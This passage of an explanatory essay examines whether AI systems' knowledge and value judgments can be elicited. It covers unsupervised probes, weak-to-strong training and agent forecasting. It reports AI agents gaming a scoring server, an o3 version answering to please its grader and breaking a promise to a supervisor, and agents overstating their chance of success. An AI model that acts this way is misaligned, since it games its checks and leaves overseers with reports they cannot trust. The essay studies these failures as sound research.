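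The most relevant result for value judgments comes from a dataset of statements examined by PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each statement is labeled for factual accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the model was asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers tracked political leaning. When it was asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods still tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combine many directions in the model's activations, starting with those along which the activations vary most.

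This should worry anyone who plans to ask about a public project. In relocation plans, compulsory buyouts are associated with one political side and private levees with another. A method that returned those associations would give answers that looked sensible and consistent, even when the council asked a factual question, such as whether the cost estimate was accurate.

### Sums and the right to bear arms

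The last problem arises when a question has no settled answer. To test this on a 70-billion-parameter model, Canavan and colleagues mixed proposed solutions to school maths problems with political statements, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They edited the statements so that none could count as objectively right or wrong. A good method would give correct solutions a high truth score, incorrect ones a low score, and political statements something in between.

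They used two measures. The first was AUROC on the maths alone, which here means the chance that a correct solution gets a higher truth score than an incorrect one. The second, *relative confidence*, shows how spread out the maths scores are compared with the political ones. If *M* stands for the maths scores and *P* for the political scores, then

relative confidence = ½Var(*M*) / [½Var(*M*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(mean of *M* − mean of *P*)²]

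The denominator is the variance of the two sets mixed in equal parts. Suppose a method scores correct solutions +1 and incorrect ones −1, in equal numbers, so that Var(*M*) is 1. If it scores every political statement 0, relative confidence is 1, the ideal. If it also scores the political statements +1 and −1 in equal numbers, relative confidence is 0.5, because it scores them as confidently as the solutions. If it scores every political statement 2, relative confidence is a third, and the method is treating the political statements as truer than the correct solutions.

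Some methods scored above 0.8 on the first measure, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60% on the second. Even if the two sets of scores had the same average, 60% would mean that the political scores spread about four-fifths as widely as the maths scores.

The methods failed in different ways. Contrast-consistent search mostly separated the political statements from the maths. One combined probe did poorly on the maths. The loop that learns from its own labels did well on the maths but was overconfident about the politics. This last failure is the most dangerous of the three, because a user who checked the method only on maths would see good results.

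The model contained the information needed to avoid this. Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on correct labels, with instructions to score every political statement 0.5, and it performed well on both measures. Liga and colleagues' models could likewise classify cases as matters of morality, taste or etiquette, though much less accurately without examples in the prompt. The weakness therefore lies largely in methods that push every claim towards true or false, and correcting it required someone to have already marked which claims were normative.

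Even a moral realist should doubt a method that scores the statement about gun rights almost as confidently as a sum it can check. The realist might object that the statement is true or false, so a confident score could be correct, but the experiment gives no evidence that the confidence came from working out the moral question.

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge limits in their tests. Maths problems and political statements look so different that some methods could tell them apart by style, which would be harder if both kinds of claim came from the same relocation plan. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, or weak-to-strong training. Both of their models are small compared with current systems and had to answer without first reasoning in writing. A more capable model that could reason first might well answer that a question is contested, but an elicitation method's output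 might not reflect that.

### Failures that nobody sees

People without correct answers most need unsupervised elicitation, but they also cannot tell when it has failed. Canavan and colleagues call this the threat of silent failure. A method can look excellent on maths and standard preference data, then return something else in use, such as political leaning or a professor's opinion, with the same confidence.

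Events sometimes expose mistakes about questions of fact. If a method wrongly reports that the ridge is safe from flooding, the first wet winter may reveal the error. Events may never show whether "the plan is good" was a mistake. Twenty years later, some residents will be glad they moved and others will not, and either side could claim that the outcome supports its view.

The council could still look for warning signs before relying on an answer. It could add a note to the plan saying that a well-known professor approves of it, then change "approves" to "disapproves" and see whether the verdict changes. It could also mix in questions on which the town is known to be divided, and reject any method that answers them as confidently as it answers arithmetic questions. Both checks can catch a bad method, but a method that passes them might still be responding to some other prominent feature that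 the council didn't think to vary.

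## Can a weaker supervisor draw out better value judgments than its own?

Because label-free methods can fail without anyone noticing, the council might prefer to supply its own labels, even if some are wrong. Weak-to-strong training, in which a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor's labels, is the usual way to test how well a model can learn from flawed labels. It would succeed here if the system learned from the council's imperfect judgments of simple plans and then judged the relocation better than the council could.

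When Burns and colleagues introduced this test at OpenAI in 2023, they hoped that a strong model would already represent the tasks that matter for alignment, so that even flawed labels could draw out its knowledge. This is plausible for code, because writing the right program requires understanding the request. It is less plausible for judging whether a plan is good, which a system might never have had to do.

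### How much of the gap closes

Their measure, *performance gap recovered*, compares three test scores:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the strong model, and the ceiling is its score when it trains on correct labels instead of the supervisor's. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 available points, or 50%. The measure becomes erratic when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 64%, the student 66% and the ceiling 64.2%, the student has gained 2 points when the gap was only 0.2, so it recovers 1,000%.

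On 22 sets of yes-or-no language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor. Part of the remaining loss came from imitation, since a student trained to match the weak labels also learns some of their errors. Burns and colleagues therefore added a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for standing by its own answers:

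loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's own answer rounded to yes or no)

CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far a prediction is from its target. The weight α starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Once α reaches 0.75, the formula trains the student towards 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student still answers "yes". Without the extra term, training would pull the student towards 0.3. With this loss, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap when trained by the GPT-2-level supervisor.

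The same arithmetic causes trouble when a question has no clear answer. Suppose the student gives "the relocation is better than the levee" a probability of 0.55, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. The training target is again 0.825, so a near toss-up becomes a fairly confident yes. If the two plans are on a par, confidence in either one is a mistake. In practice, Burns and colleagues moved the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch of examples counted as yes. That suited test sets they had balanced in advance, but nobody knows in advance what share of a town's plans are good.

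Reward modelling was the task closest to a value judgment. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, using comparisons that OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT. It usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Training through a chain of intermediate models helped on chess puzzles but not on this task.

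The experimenters raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without labels showing which replies people preferred. This step was meant to make the relevant concepts more salient. Recovery reached 30 to 40% when they also stopped training at the point where the student's true accuracy peaked, but they call this cheating because it requires the correct labels.

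Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language tasks and the reward models as an open question. One possible explanation is that preference labels mix many people's tastes, so the weak labels don't point to any single concept in the strong model. The language tasks could have tested moral judgment more directly, because four of them came from ETHICS, the collection of clear-cut moral cases. But Burns and colleagues replaced dataset names with numbers in their plots for confidentiality, so readers can't tell how well the students did on the moral ones.

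### "Helpful" according to whom?

A student that learns one set of preferences may not have learned anything that applies to others. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested this with two pairs of models. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one. They trained each student on one of three helpfulness preference datasets or one of three harmlessness preference datasets, then tested it on the other two in the same group.

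The table shows the percentage of human or model preferences that each Llama model predicted correctly after training on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset labelled by people. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Tested on | Weak supervisor | Student | Student with anchoring | Strong model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
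| UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 73.5 |

On Anthropic Helpful, the ordinary student was barely better than guessing. Weak supervision was not the main problem, because the strong model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels did little better, at 61%, while the same model reached 72.6% after training on Anthropic Helpful's labels.

Across all the models and datasets, ordinary students scored 6.37 points lower on an unfamiliar dataset than a strong model trained on that dataset's own labels. Le and colleagues found that 5.22 of those points remained even when the strong model learned from the *correct* labels of its original dataset. The weak supervisor's errors accounted for only the other 1.15.

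Their remedy, *anchoring*, targets the smaller part, which is due to weak supervision. They suspect that training on one dataset pulls the model's internal features towards that dataset's peculiarities. They therefore keep a frozen copy of the original strong model during training and add a penalty for the squared distance between the student's hidden states and the copy's. This discourages large changes to the student's features while still letting it learn from the weak labels. Anchoring cut the part due to weak supervision from 1.15 points to 0.23, but it did not fix every case. A Qwen student anchored during training on HelpSteer3 still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful.

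The paper's title makes the failure sound more general than it is. In 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, an ordinary student still beat its supervisor. But the size of a student's gain on the familiar dataset was a poor guide to its gain on unfamiliar ones. In one case, a Qwen supervisor scored 87.97% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, while its student scored 89.20% with the confidence loss and the ceiling was 88.05%. The formula gives a recovery of 1,537.5% because the ceiling beat the supervisor by only 0.08 points, or about one of the 1,222 test pairs. On Anthropic Harmless, the same student did slightly worse than its supervisor.

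The 5.22 points probably reflect differences in what the datasets count as good, though Le and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in their prompts and style. Anthropic's labels are people's simple choices between two replies, HelpSteer3's are graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4. Preferred replies averaged 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. If the council trained a system on its past verdicts about road schemes, even perfectly recorded verdicts might be of little use for judging the relocation, where people weigh things that no road scheme affected.

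### A search that closed almost the whole gap

The most impressive result on preferences points the other way. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked in parallel, ran their own experiments and shared findings on a forum. After five days and about $18,000 of computing, the agents had recovered 97%, on tests that included datasets the larger model had not trained on.

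One of their methods, which recovered 93%, combined weak labels with contrast-consistent search. The search's probe doesn't show which end of its scale means "preferred", so the agents picked the end that agreed with most of the weak supervisor's labels. They then trained mainly on the examples where the probe and the supervisor agreed. This uses poor labels efficiently, because even if a supervisor is right only somewhat more often than wrong, the majority of its labels can settle a single yes-or-no choice quite reliably.

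A later step in the same method adjusted the student to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies were swapped. A probability of one half scored zero, so this step, like the confidence loss, did not allow for the answer "neither is better".

The 97% also depended on feedback from the true labels, which the council would not have. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that used those labels to compute the performance gap recovered. Wen and colleagues concede that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, the data on which researchers tune a method. Some agents exploited the server by training with many random seeds and keeping whichever happened to score best, or by changing one uncertain answer at a time to learn from the score which label was correct. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment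 Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified such entries. But even without cheating, the agents used thousands of hints about the right answers to decide which methods to keep, and no server could score the council's system against the right verdict on the relocation.

A fairer test applies the finished methods without further searching. After some retuning, the best one recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code. The team also tried one of the top ideas with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production data about which replies people find helpful. It improved accuracy by half a point, which was within the noise. The method starts from the untrained model's own preferences between two replies, and on these data the preferences were too slight to correct the weak labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely, by having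 the model choose A or B without reasoning first. That may be right, but the preferences would also be slight if the model had no settled judgment about many of the pairs.

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training for this experiment because it has a single, objective measure of success. It hopes methods found this way could later help with "fuzzier" problems. For preferences, the measure is less objective than it looks.

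### What does a perfect score mean?

In all of these experiments, the correct answer is defined by somebody's choice. Burns and colleagues count a reply as better if the person labelling the pair preferred it. A recovery of 100% therefore means the student agrees with the labellers as often as a strong model trained directly on their choices. A student that judged better than the labellers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them, as in the Alpaca test of ICM.

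Le and colleagues' experiments offer no way to check a disputed label as one could check a disputed sum, and the "correct" labels in UltraFeedback are another language model's opinions. Le and colleagues also removed every pair whose two replies had equal scores, since a tie gives no clear preference to learn from. This is reasonable for training a reward model, but it leaves out the comparisons most like the ridge and the levee.

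The problem also affects attempts to measure the dangers of weak supervision. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the strong model is confidently wrong while its weak supervisor is unsure. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the strong model would give the reply people preferred a probability below 0.4, while the supervisor would give it a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. They call the share of the strong model's errors that are of this kind *blind-spot deception*, although the measure involves no intent to deceive. This share was most closely associated with variation in the strong model's own scores, which they suggest using as an early warning.

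For questions of fact, it makes sense to watch for the strong model's confident errors where the supervisor is unsure, because the supervisor cannot catch them. But the supervisor may be unsure about a preference because people are divided. The strong model's confident choice could be a mistake, a minority view that many reasonable people share, or a better judgment than the human label. Osooli and colleagues treat the human labels as the ground truth, so their measure counts all three as errors.

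Labels can also reward features that have little to do with quality. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) analysed four preference datasets and found that the preferred replies were longer on average in every one. On a small dataset labelled mainly by graduate students, a rule that picked the longer reply matched the human choice 70% of the time, compared with 52% on Anthropic's much larger collection. A student could therefore close part of the gap on the first dataset by learning that people like long answers. The researchers also found that words from a list of harmful terms were more common in rejected replies in Anthropic's human-labelled data, but more common in preferred replies in the two datasets labelled by GPT-4. The counts are small, but a student that learned faithfully from the labels would learn to avoid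 these words from Anthropic's data and to favour them from the GPT-4-labelled data.

The experiments also differ from the river town's problem because they use a small model as the weak supervisor and people's choices as the higher standard, whereas in the town people are the weak supervisor and there is no higher standard to score against. An experimenter could get closer to the town's situation by collecting two sets of verdicts from the same people, one made quickly from a summary and one made after weeks of reading and argument. The student would train on the quick verdicts and be tested on whether it predicted the considered ones better than the quick verdicts did. Unlike a test against more quick verdicts, this would show whether weak labels can draw out a considered verdict, at least on questions small enough for people to reach one.

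### When the student learns about its grader

A student model trained by people may learn to predict their judgments. Burns and colleagues expected this risk to be greater with future models than with the ones they used. Evidence from 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning with an automated grader can push models in that direction.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's o3 model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data beside the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the user's request and answered 4. Such cases are suggestive, but a model may also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

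The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what a model believes and watched what it did. They trained one copy of the model on invented articles and papers implying that the grader prefers a certain feature, such as a compact way of writing loops in code, and that users or the company's leadership prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If *f* is the feature, *G* the grader and *D* the other party, then

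grader gap = rate of *f* when *G* wants *f* and *D* does not − rate of *f* when *D* wants *f* and *G* does not

A model that ignores both parties scores zero, and one that always follows the grader scores 100. If the model learned only that the grader likes compact loops, it might reasonably infer that users like them too, so the two parties need to conflict.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They report that the grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during training, while the corresponding gaps between other parties stayed fairly flat. They then ran tests of honesty instead of coding style. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then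 finds that it can't finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The upward trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and these versions of o3 are not the one that OpenAI released. As a side effect, training on invented documents made the early version keep its promises more often whichever belief it had learned, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. But the difference between the two beliefs is hard to explain that way, since both copies were trained on documents about honesty. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the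 ordinary version.

This matters for weak supervision because the grader is the supervisor. A model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues note that the usual remedy, training on a wider range of cases, may then fail, because a model that correctly predicts the grader earns full reward on the new cases too. The confidence loss might not help either, because it encourages a student to favour its own prediction over a mistaken label, and that prediction could be about what the grader will accept.

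In the town's case, the grader might be a panel of council officers who score draft plans. A system that had learned to predict the panel's judgments would be a human simulator. Its verdict on the relocation would repeat the panel's opinion with more confidence, and the system would seem to know more than the panel.

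## Does a model know whether a long plan will work before it is tried?

The panel would be scoring a plan that nobody has carried out, so part of its verdict is a forecast. "Is the relocation good?" contains three questions:

- *What will happen* if the town follows the plan?
- *Will the plan meet its aim*, such as getting people out of the river's reach?
- *Is the result worth having*, given what the town spends and gives up?

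Only the last question requires a value judgment. The other two are about events, and a system that can write the plan may not have answered them.

Whether the plan will achieve its aim is a definite question only if the council has said what counts as success. Suppose it wants nine households in ten to live on the ridge by 2046, with no occupied home flooded since the move began. The chance of success is then the total probability of the futures that meet both conditions. Estimating that chance takes less than a full forecast, so a system could correctly give the plan a 70% chance and have little idea how it might fail. The council would care a great deal whether failure meant that a few reluctant families stayed behind or that the town ran out of money in 2037 with the move half finished.

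A system may fail to give a useful forecast for three reasons. The forecast may be *unreported*, meaning the system has it but doesn't pass it on. It may be *uncomputed*, meaning the system has the evidence but hasn't worked out the answer. Or the outcome may be *undetermined* by any evidence available now, such as whether a council elected in 2038 will keep paying for the buyouts. Elicitation helps only with an unreported forecast. Which reason applies depends partly on how the system arrived at its plan.

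### Searching over predicted outcomes

A planner like the SmartVault's has to make forecasts, because it chooses between action sequences by predicting their outcomes. If the relocation system compared thousands of buyout schedules by their predicted flood damage and survey results, its predictor has forecasts of both for the schedule it recommends, and the council could ask to see them. The council would need elicitation to learn about the conditions underlying those forecasts, such as contaminated soil.

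These forecasts become less detailed as the plan gets longer. The SmartVault picks all its actions at once, but Christiano and colleagues note that a realistic system would act, observe the results and plan again. A forecast of the ridge in 2040 must therefore include a forecast of the choices the system will make in 2035. Christiano and colleagues imagine the system modelling future copies of itself as they run similar searches. They also expect it to use heuristics that predict some feature of a possible future without working through that future in detail. The system might have learned that schemes like this usually overrun by a third, without having predicted which contract would overrun. A reporter could pass on this rule of thumb, but the system would have no explanation of the overrun for the reporter to translate.

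A practical planner would also take learned shortcuts. One is a value function, a network that estimates how well things will turn out from a given point, by the planner's own scoring, without working out the steps in between. Its output is a single number that combines what the planner expects to happen with how highly it scores that outcome. If the number is low for a certain schedule, the council can't tell whether the system expects floods or something else that its scoring rule penalizes.

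### Acting from rewarded habits

A system can also learn by trial and reward, without any step that predicts consequences. Christiano and colleagues say that their problem carries over almost word for word to systems trained this way, provided that training has given them knowledge that helps them score well. But a system can score well from habit, without such knowledge. The relocation system might open the school early because plans that did so scored well in training, without representing any family's decision to move. It would then not have computed a forecast of how many families will follow the school.

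Training a network to make good choices can nevertheless teach it to look ahead, even if nobody designed it to. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, the part of a strong chess engine that proposes a move directly from the position. They found that activations on the squares of future moves had unusually large effects on the network's choice, and that some attention heads carried information between the squares of later and earlier moves. A simple probe could read out the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process board states up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though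 how far it looks varies greatly with the position.

Anthropic researchers found a similar kind of planning in a language model in 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, it represented candidate words for the end of a line before it wrote the line's first word. When the researchers suppressed one candidate, the model wrote a line that ended with a different one.

A system that seems to act from habit may have a forecast it doesn't report. The chess evidence shows that this can happen, but probably overstates how often it does, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear result at the end of every game. No training set contains thousands of relocated towns tracked for twenty years, so a relocation planner would be under much less pressure to learn to look that far ahead.

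Even if a system looks ahead, it may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the chess analysis on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concludes that learned priors override look-ahead. This is the best case for elicitation, since a probe could recover a line of play that the network worked out and then didn't follow. But it also means that finding a sensible forecast inside a planner doesn't show that the plan is based on it.

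### Reasoning at the time

Most current AI agents are language models that work towards a goal in steps, writing out their reasoning as they go. They may not form a forecast of success until asked for one. The council can still ask, and experimenters have tested whether the answers are accurate.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three coding agents 100 software repairs, which on average required changes to 107 lines across four files. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success before the work began, when it could read the code but not run it, and again after reading the finished repair.

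The table compares the estimates with what happened. The AUROC columns show how well the estimates separated successes from failures, with 0.5 for guessing.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

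All three models were far too confident. They were slightly better at telling successes from failures before seeing the repair than after, although with only 100 tasks none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk, then raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy but wrong solution. A long, polished relocation plan could have the same effect on a system reviewing it.

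Overconfidence and poor discrimination need different remedies. If a model estimates a 73% chance of success but succeeds 35% of the time, someone with a record of its past work can scale its estimates down. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this shrank the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling does not change which tasks the model rates as more likely to succeed, so its estimates would still be little help in choosing between plans. The council could not even rescale the system's estimates, because it has no record of towns that the system has moved.

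Asking again partway through did not help much. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but a fall was not a sign of failure, and Claude's confidence dropped slightly more when it succeeded. Asking several models was no more reliable. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

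These models are no longer the newest, and the tasks took at most about 15 minutes, but later studies find the same pattern. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents halfway through long web searches had an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the searches succeeded. Estimates at the final step were better calibrated but still too high. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing a task in a computer terminal from its description alone. The estimates exceeded actual success by 13 to 15 percentage points for the best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, and by 38 to 41 for the small Qwen3.5-9B. Every model lowered its estimates on the harder of the two task sets, which shows some sense of difficulty, but none lowered them enough.

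An agent can know how hard a task is without knowing whether a particular attempt at it will succeed. Suppose it gives easy tasks a 90% chance of success and hard ones 20%. Its predictions will score well over a mixed set of tasks even if it can't tell which of two attempts at the *same* task will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore separates foresight from the difficulty of the task and from how far the agent has progressed. It defines the right confidence at each step as the probability that the whole attempt will succeed given everything that has happened so far, because on a long task many different steps could be correct and only the final result shows whether the attempt worked. The council needs this kind of foresight because it already knows that moving a town is hard and wants to know which of two schedules for the move is more likely to work.

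### Inner models and notes

A capable system might also build a separate forecaster. Christiano and colleagues discuss this in an appendix on *learned optimization*, which covers trained models that themselves learn or search. Once the relocation system knew that it was dealing with households, it might train a small model to simulate how families respond when their neighbours leave. The forecast of who will move would then be in the small model, which may have latent knowledge of its own.

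A reporter trained on the outer system has no ready-made way to read an inner model's knowledge. It would have to work out how to translate each new inner model, solving a small version of the original problem every time someone asks a question. Christiano and colleagues worry that training would instead produce a *meta-human-simulator*. This reporter would fit a translator to the inner model by rewarding answers that a person would give, and would do just as well in training as one that translated correctly.

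In the other example, a system uses an inner model to decide what to do in a "cognitive scratchspace", which could be as simple as pen and paper or a calculator. Relevant knowledge might then be in the inner model used to choose a calculation or in the calculation itself, and eliciting the knowledge in one place would not elicit the knowledge in the other.

They sketch three approaches:

1. Training could aim to locate the inner model and hand it to people, who would then apply elicitation to it directly.
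2. The system could have to supply a certificate with each answer, meaning evidence that the answer is good. One example is that it came from the fastest reporter that gets the training cases right.
3. A method that works on the outer system might carry over to the inner ones unchanged. They are somewhat sceptical of this, because a powerful model could probably tell when a question could not have come from its training data, and might answer such questions badly.

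Christiano and colleagues say they have "very little idea" how hard elicitation will be here. They expect their best practical techniques to stop working for large enough models of this kind.

Forecasts are easier to check when a system does its intermediate work in words or files, as AI forecasting systems already do. The top system in one 2026 contest, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final probability. No single model needs to hold the whole forecast before the last step, but much of what went into it is in text that a person can read. The council could ask for the relocation system's simulations, spreadsheets and notes before trying to read its activations. Whether those records contain a forecast depends on whether the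 system simulated the plan it finally proposed.

### How far ahead do good forecasts reach?

Forecasting contests show what AI systems can work out when asked a definite question about the world. They usually use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

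In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best language model scored 0.101 on its forecasting contest, ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in such contests, scored 0.081. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often need judgment about one-off events. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

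Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

These results concern the near future. All 297 scored questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest were about events due between January and May, and no twenty-year forecast by a 2026 system can be scored yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it an open question whether good calibration on well-specified questions would extend to fuzzier ones with long horizons. Early rankings have also been unstable. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points out in *What ForecastBench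 Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one was still above it in April, after more questions had resolved.

Researchers can test long-range forecasts without a long wait by using a simulated world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which rival civilizations found cities, develop technologies and go to war. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast its state at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. The nine models compared most fully had an average Brier score of 0.205 at turn 90, a peak of 0.287 in between, and 0.264 at turn 270, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. They could answer questions about the report itself almost perfectly, so misreading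 it was not the main problem. Lee and colleagues have not yet compared the models with experts on these questions, and the game is much simpler than a real town.

More capable models can make worse long-range forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 models for a spread of possible values, such as the size of a civilization's treasury, rather than a yes or no. The correlation between accuracy and an index of general capability was +0.67 thirty turns ahead but −0.42 at 210 turns, where more capable models tended to do worse. The same reversal appeared in simulated epidemics, American house prices before the 2000s crash and 1,339 records of measles seasons. It seems to require accelerating growth that may then crash. More capable models extrapolate the growth further, so their high-end estimates end up far above the outcome. When steady growth was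 followed by a similar crash, the more capable models did better, as usual.

On yes-or-no questions about the same game, more capable models made *better* forecasts (+0.45). The difference matters for the council because "will the plan meet its aim?" is a yes-or-no question and "what will happen?" is not. If the council chose a system for its record of predicting whether plans met their targets, that system could still badly misjudge a runaway cost, such as land prices on the ridge after the town announces the move. Many towns could make the same mistake if they all consulted similar systems. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes the change from human to AI forecasting as replacing idiosyncratic human error with systematic model error.

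Judging a plan also requires a causal forecast, which predicts what will happen *because* of the plan. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes this from a conditional forecast, which predicts only what tends to happen if some event occurs. For example, towns that relocate may shrink more than others, but perhaps because flooding had already ruined them. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. The experts Alexander consulted thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters a year later. Freeciv allows a direct test of causal forecasts, because an experimenter can copy a saved game, change one thing and play on from there. Lee and colleagues have piloted this by changing a civilization's government and by adding 500 gold to its treasury, but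 they regard the pilots as demonstrations.

### Why the forecast is missing

When the relocation system gives a poor forecast, the council needs to know why, because the three possible reasons call for different responses.

If a model has a forecast that it doesn't report, its internal states should predict success better than its stated confidence does. An experimenter could test this by training a probe on an agent's activations before it starts work and comparing the probe's predictions with the agent's stated confidence. Using repeated attempts at the same tasks would keep differences in difficulty from deciding the result. Kaddour and colleagues asked their agents for numerical estimates but did not examine their activations, so some of the agents they found overconfident could have had better estimates internally. If the probe did no better than the agent, that would suggest the agent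 had no better estimate to elicit, though a better probe might still find one.

If a forecast is poor because the system hasn't worked through the evidence, more work on the same evidence should improve it. Kaddour and colleagues found some evidence of this when they told model reviewers to look for bugs instead of asking whether a repair was correct. One ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it found that another part of the program would still drop the new information. The repair failed. Both reviewers had access to the same code, so the first had only failed to check it carefully enough. The bug-hunting instruction made Gemini and Claude better at telling correct repairs from incorrect ones, although the gains could be chance. GPT-5.2-Codex only lowered its estimates across the board.

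Sometimes a system has the relevant fact but does not use it. Merrill and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 figures from Brazil's hyperinflation in the late 1980s. It wrote that prices "could also stabilize (currency reform)" but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. In separate tests, models correctly identified hyperinflation crises in 46 of 48 cases. Elicitation could recover the fact that currency reforms end hyperinflations, but not a forecast that uses this fact, because the model never made one.

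No amount of analysis can remove the uncertainty about an undetermined outcome. In a simulated world, researchers can measure this uncertainty by replaying the same starting position many times with different random numbers, as Lee and colleagues propose. If a civilization survives in half the replays, the best possible forecast is a 50% chance of survival, and a more confident forecast is a mistake even if the predicted outcome happens.

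Because events happen only once, it is hard to tell, even afterwards, whether the evidence left an outcome open or the forecaster failed to work it out. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 leading forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. When AI did solve one, it was unclear whether the forecasters had misread the evidence or had lacked the evidence to predict it. If the relocation system gives the plan a 50% chance, the council will face the same doubt and must decide whether to pay for more analysis or accept that nobody can yet say.

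## How could an AI be guided without being asked what is good?

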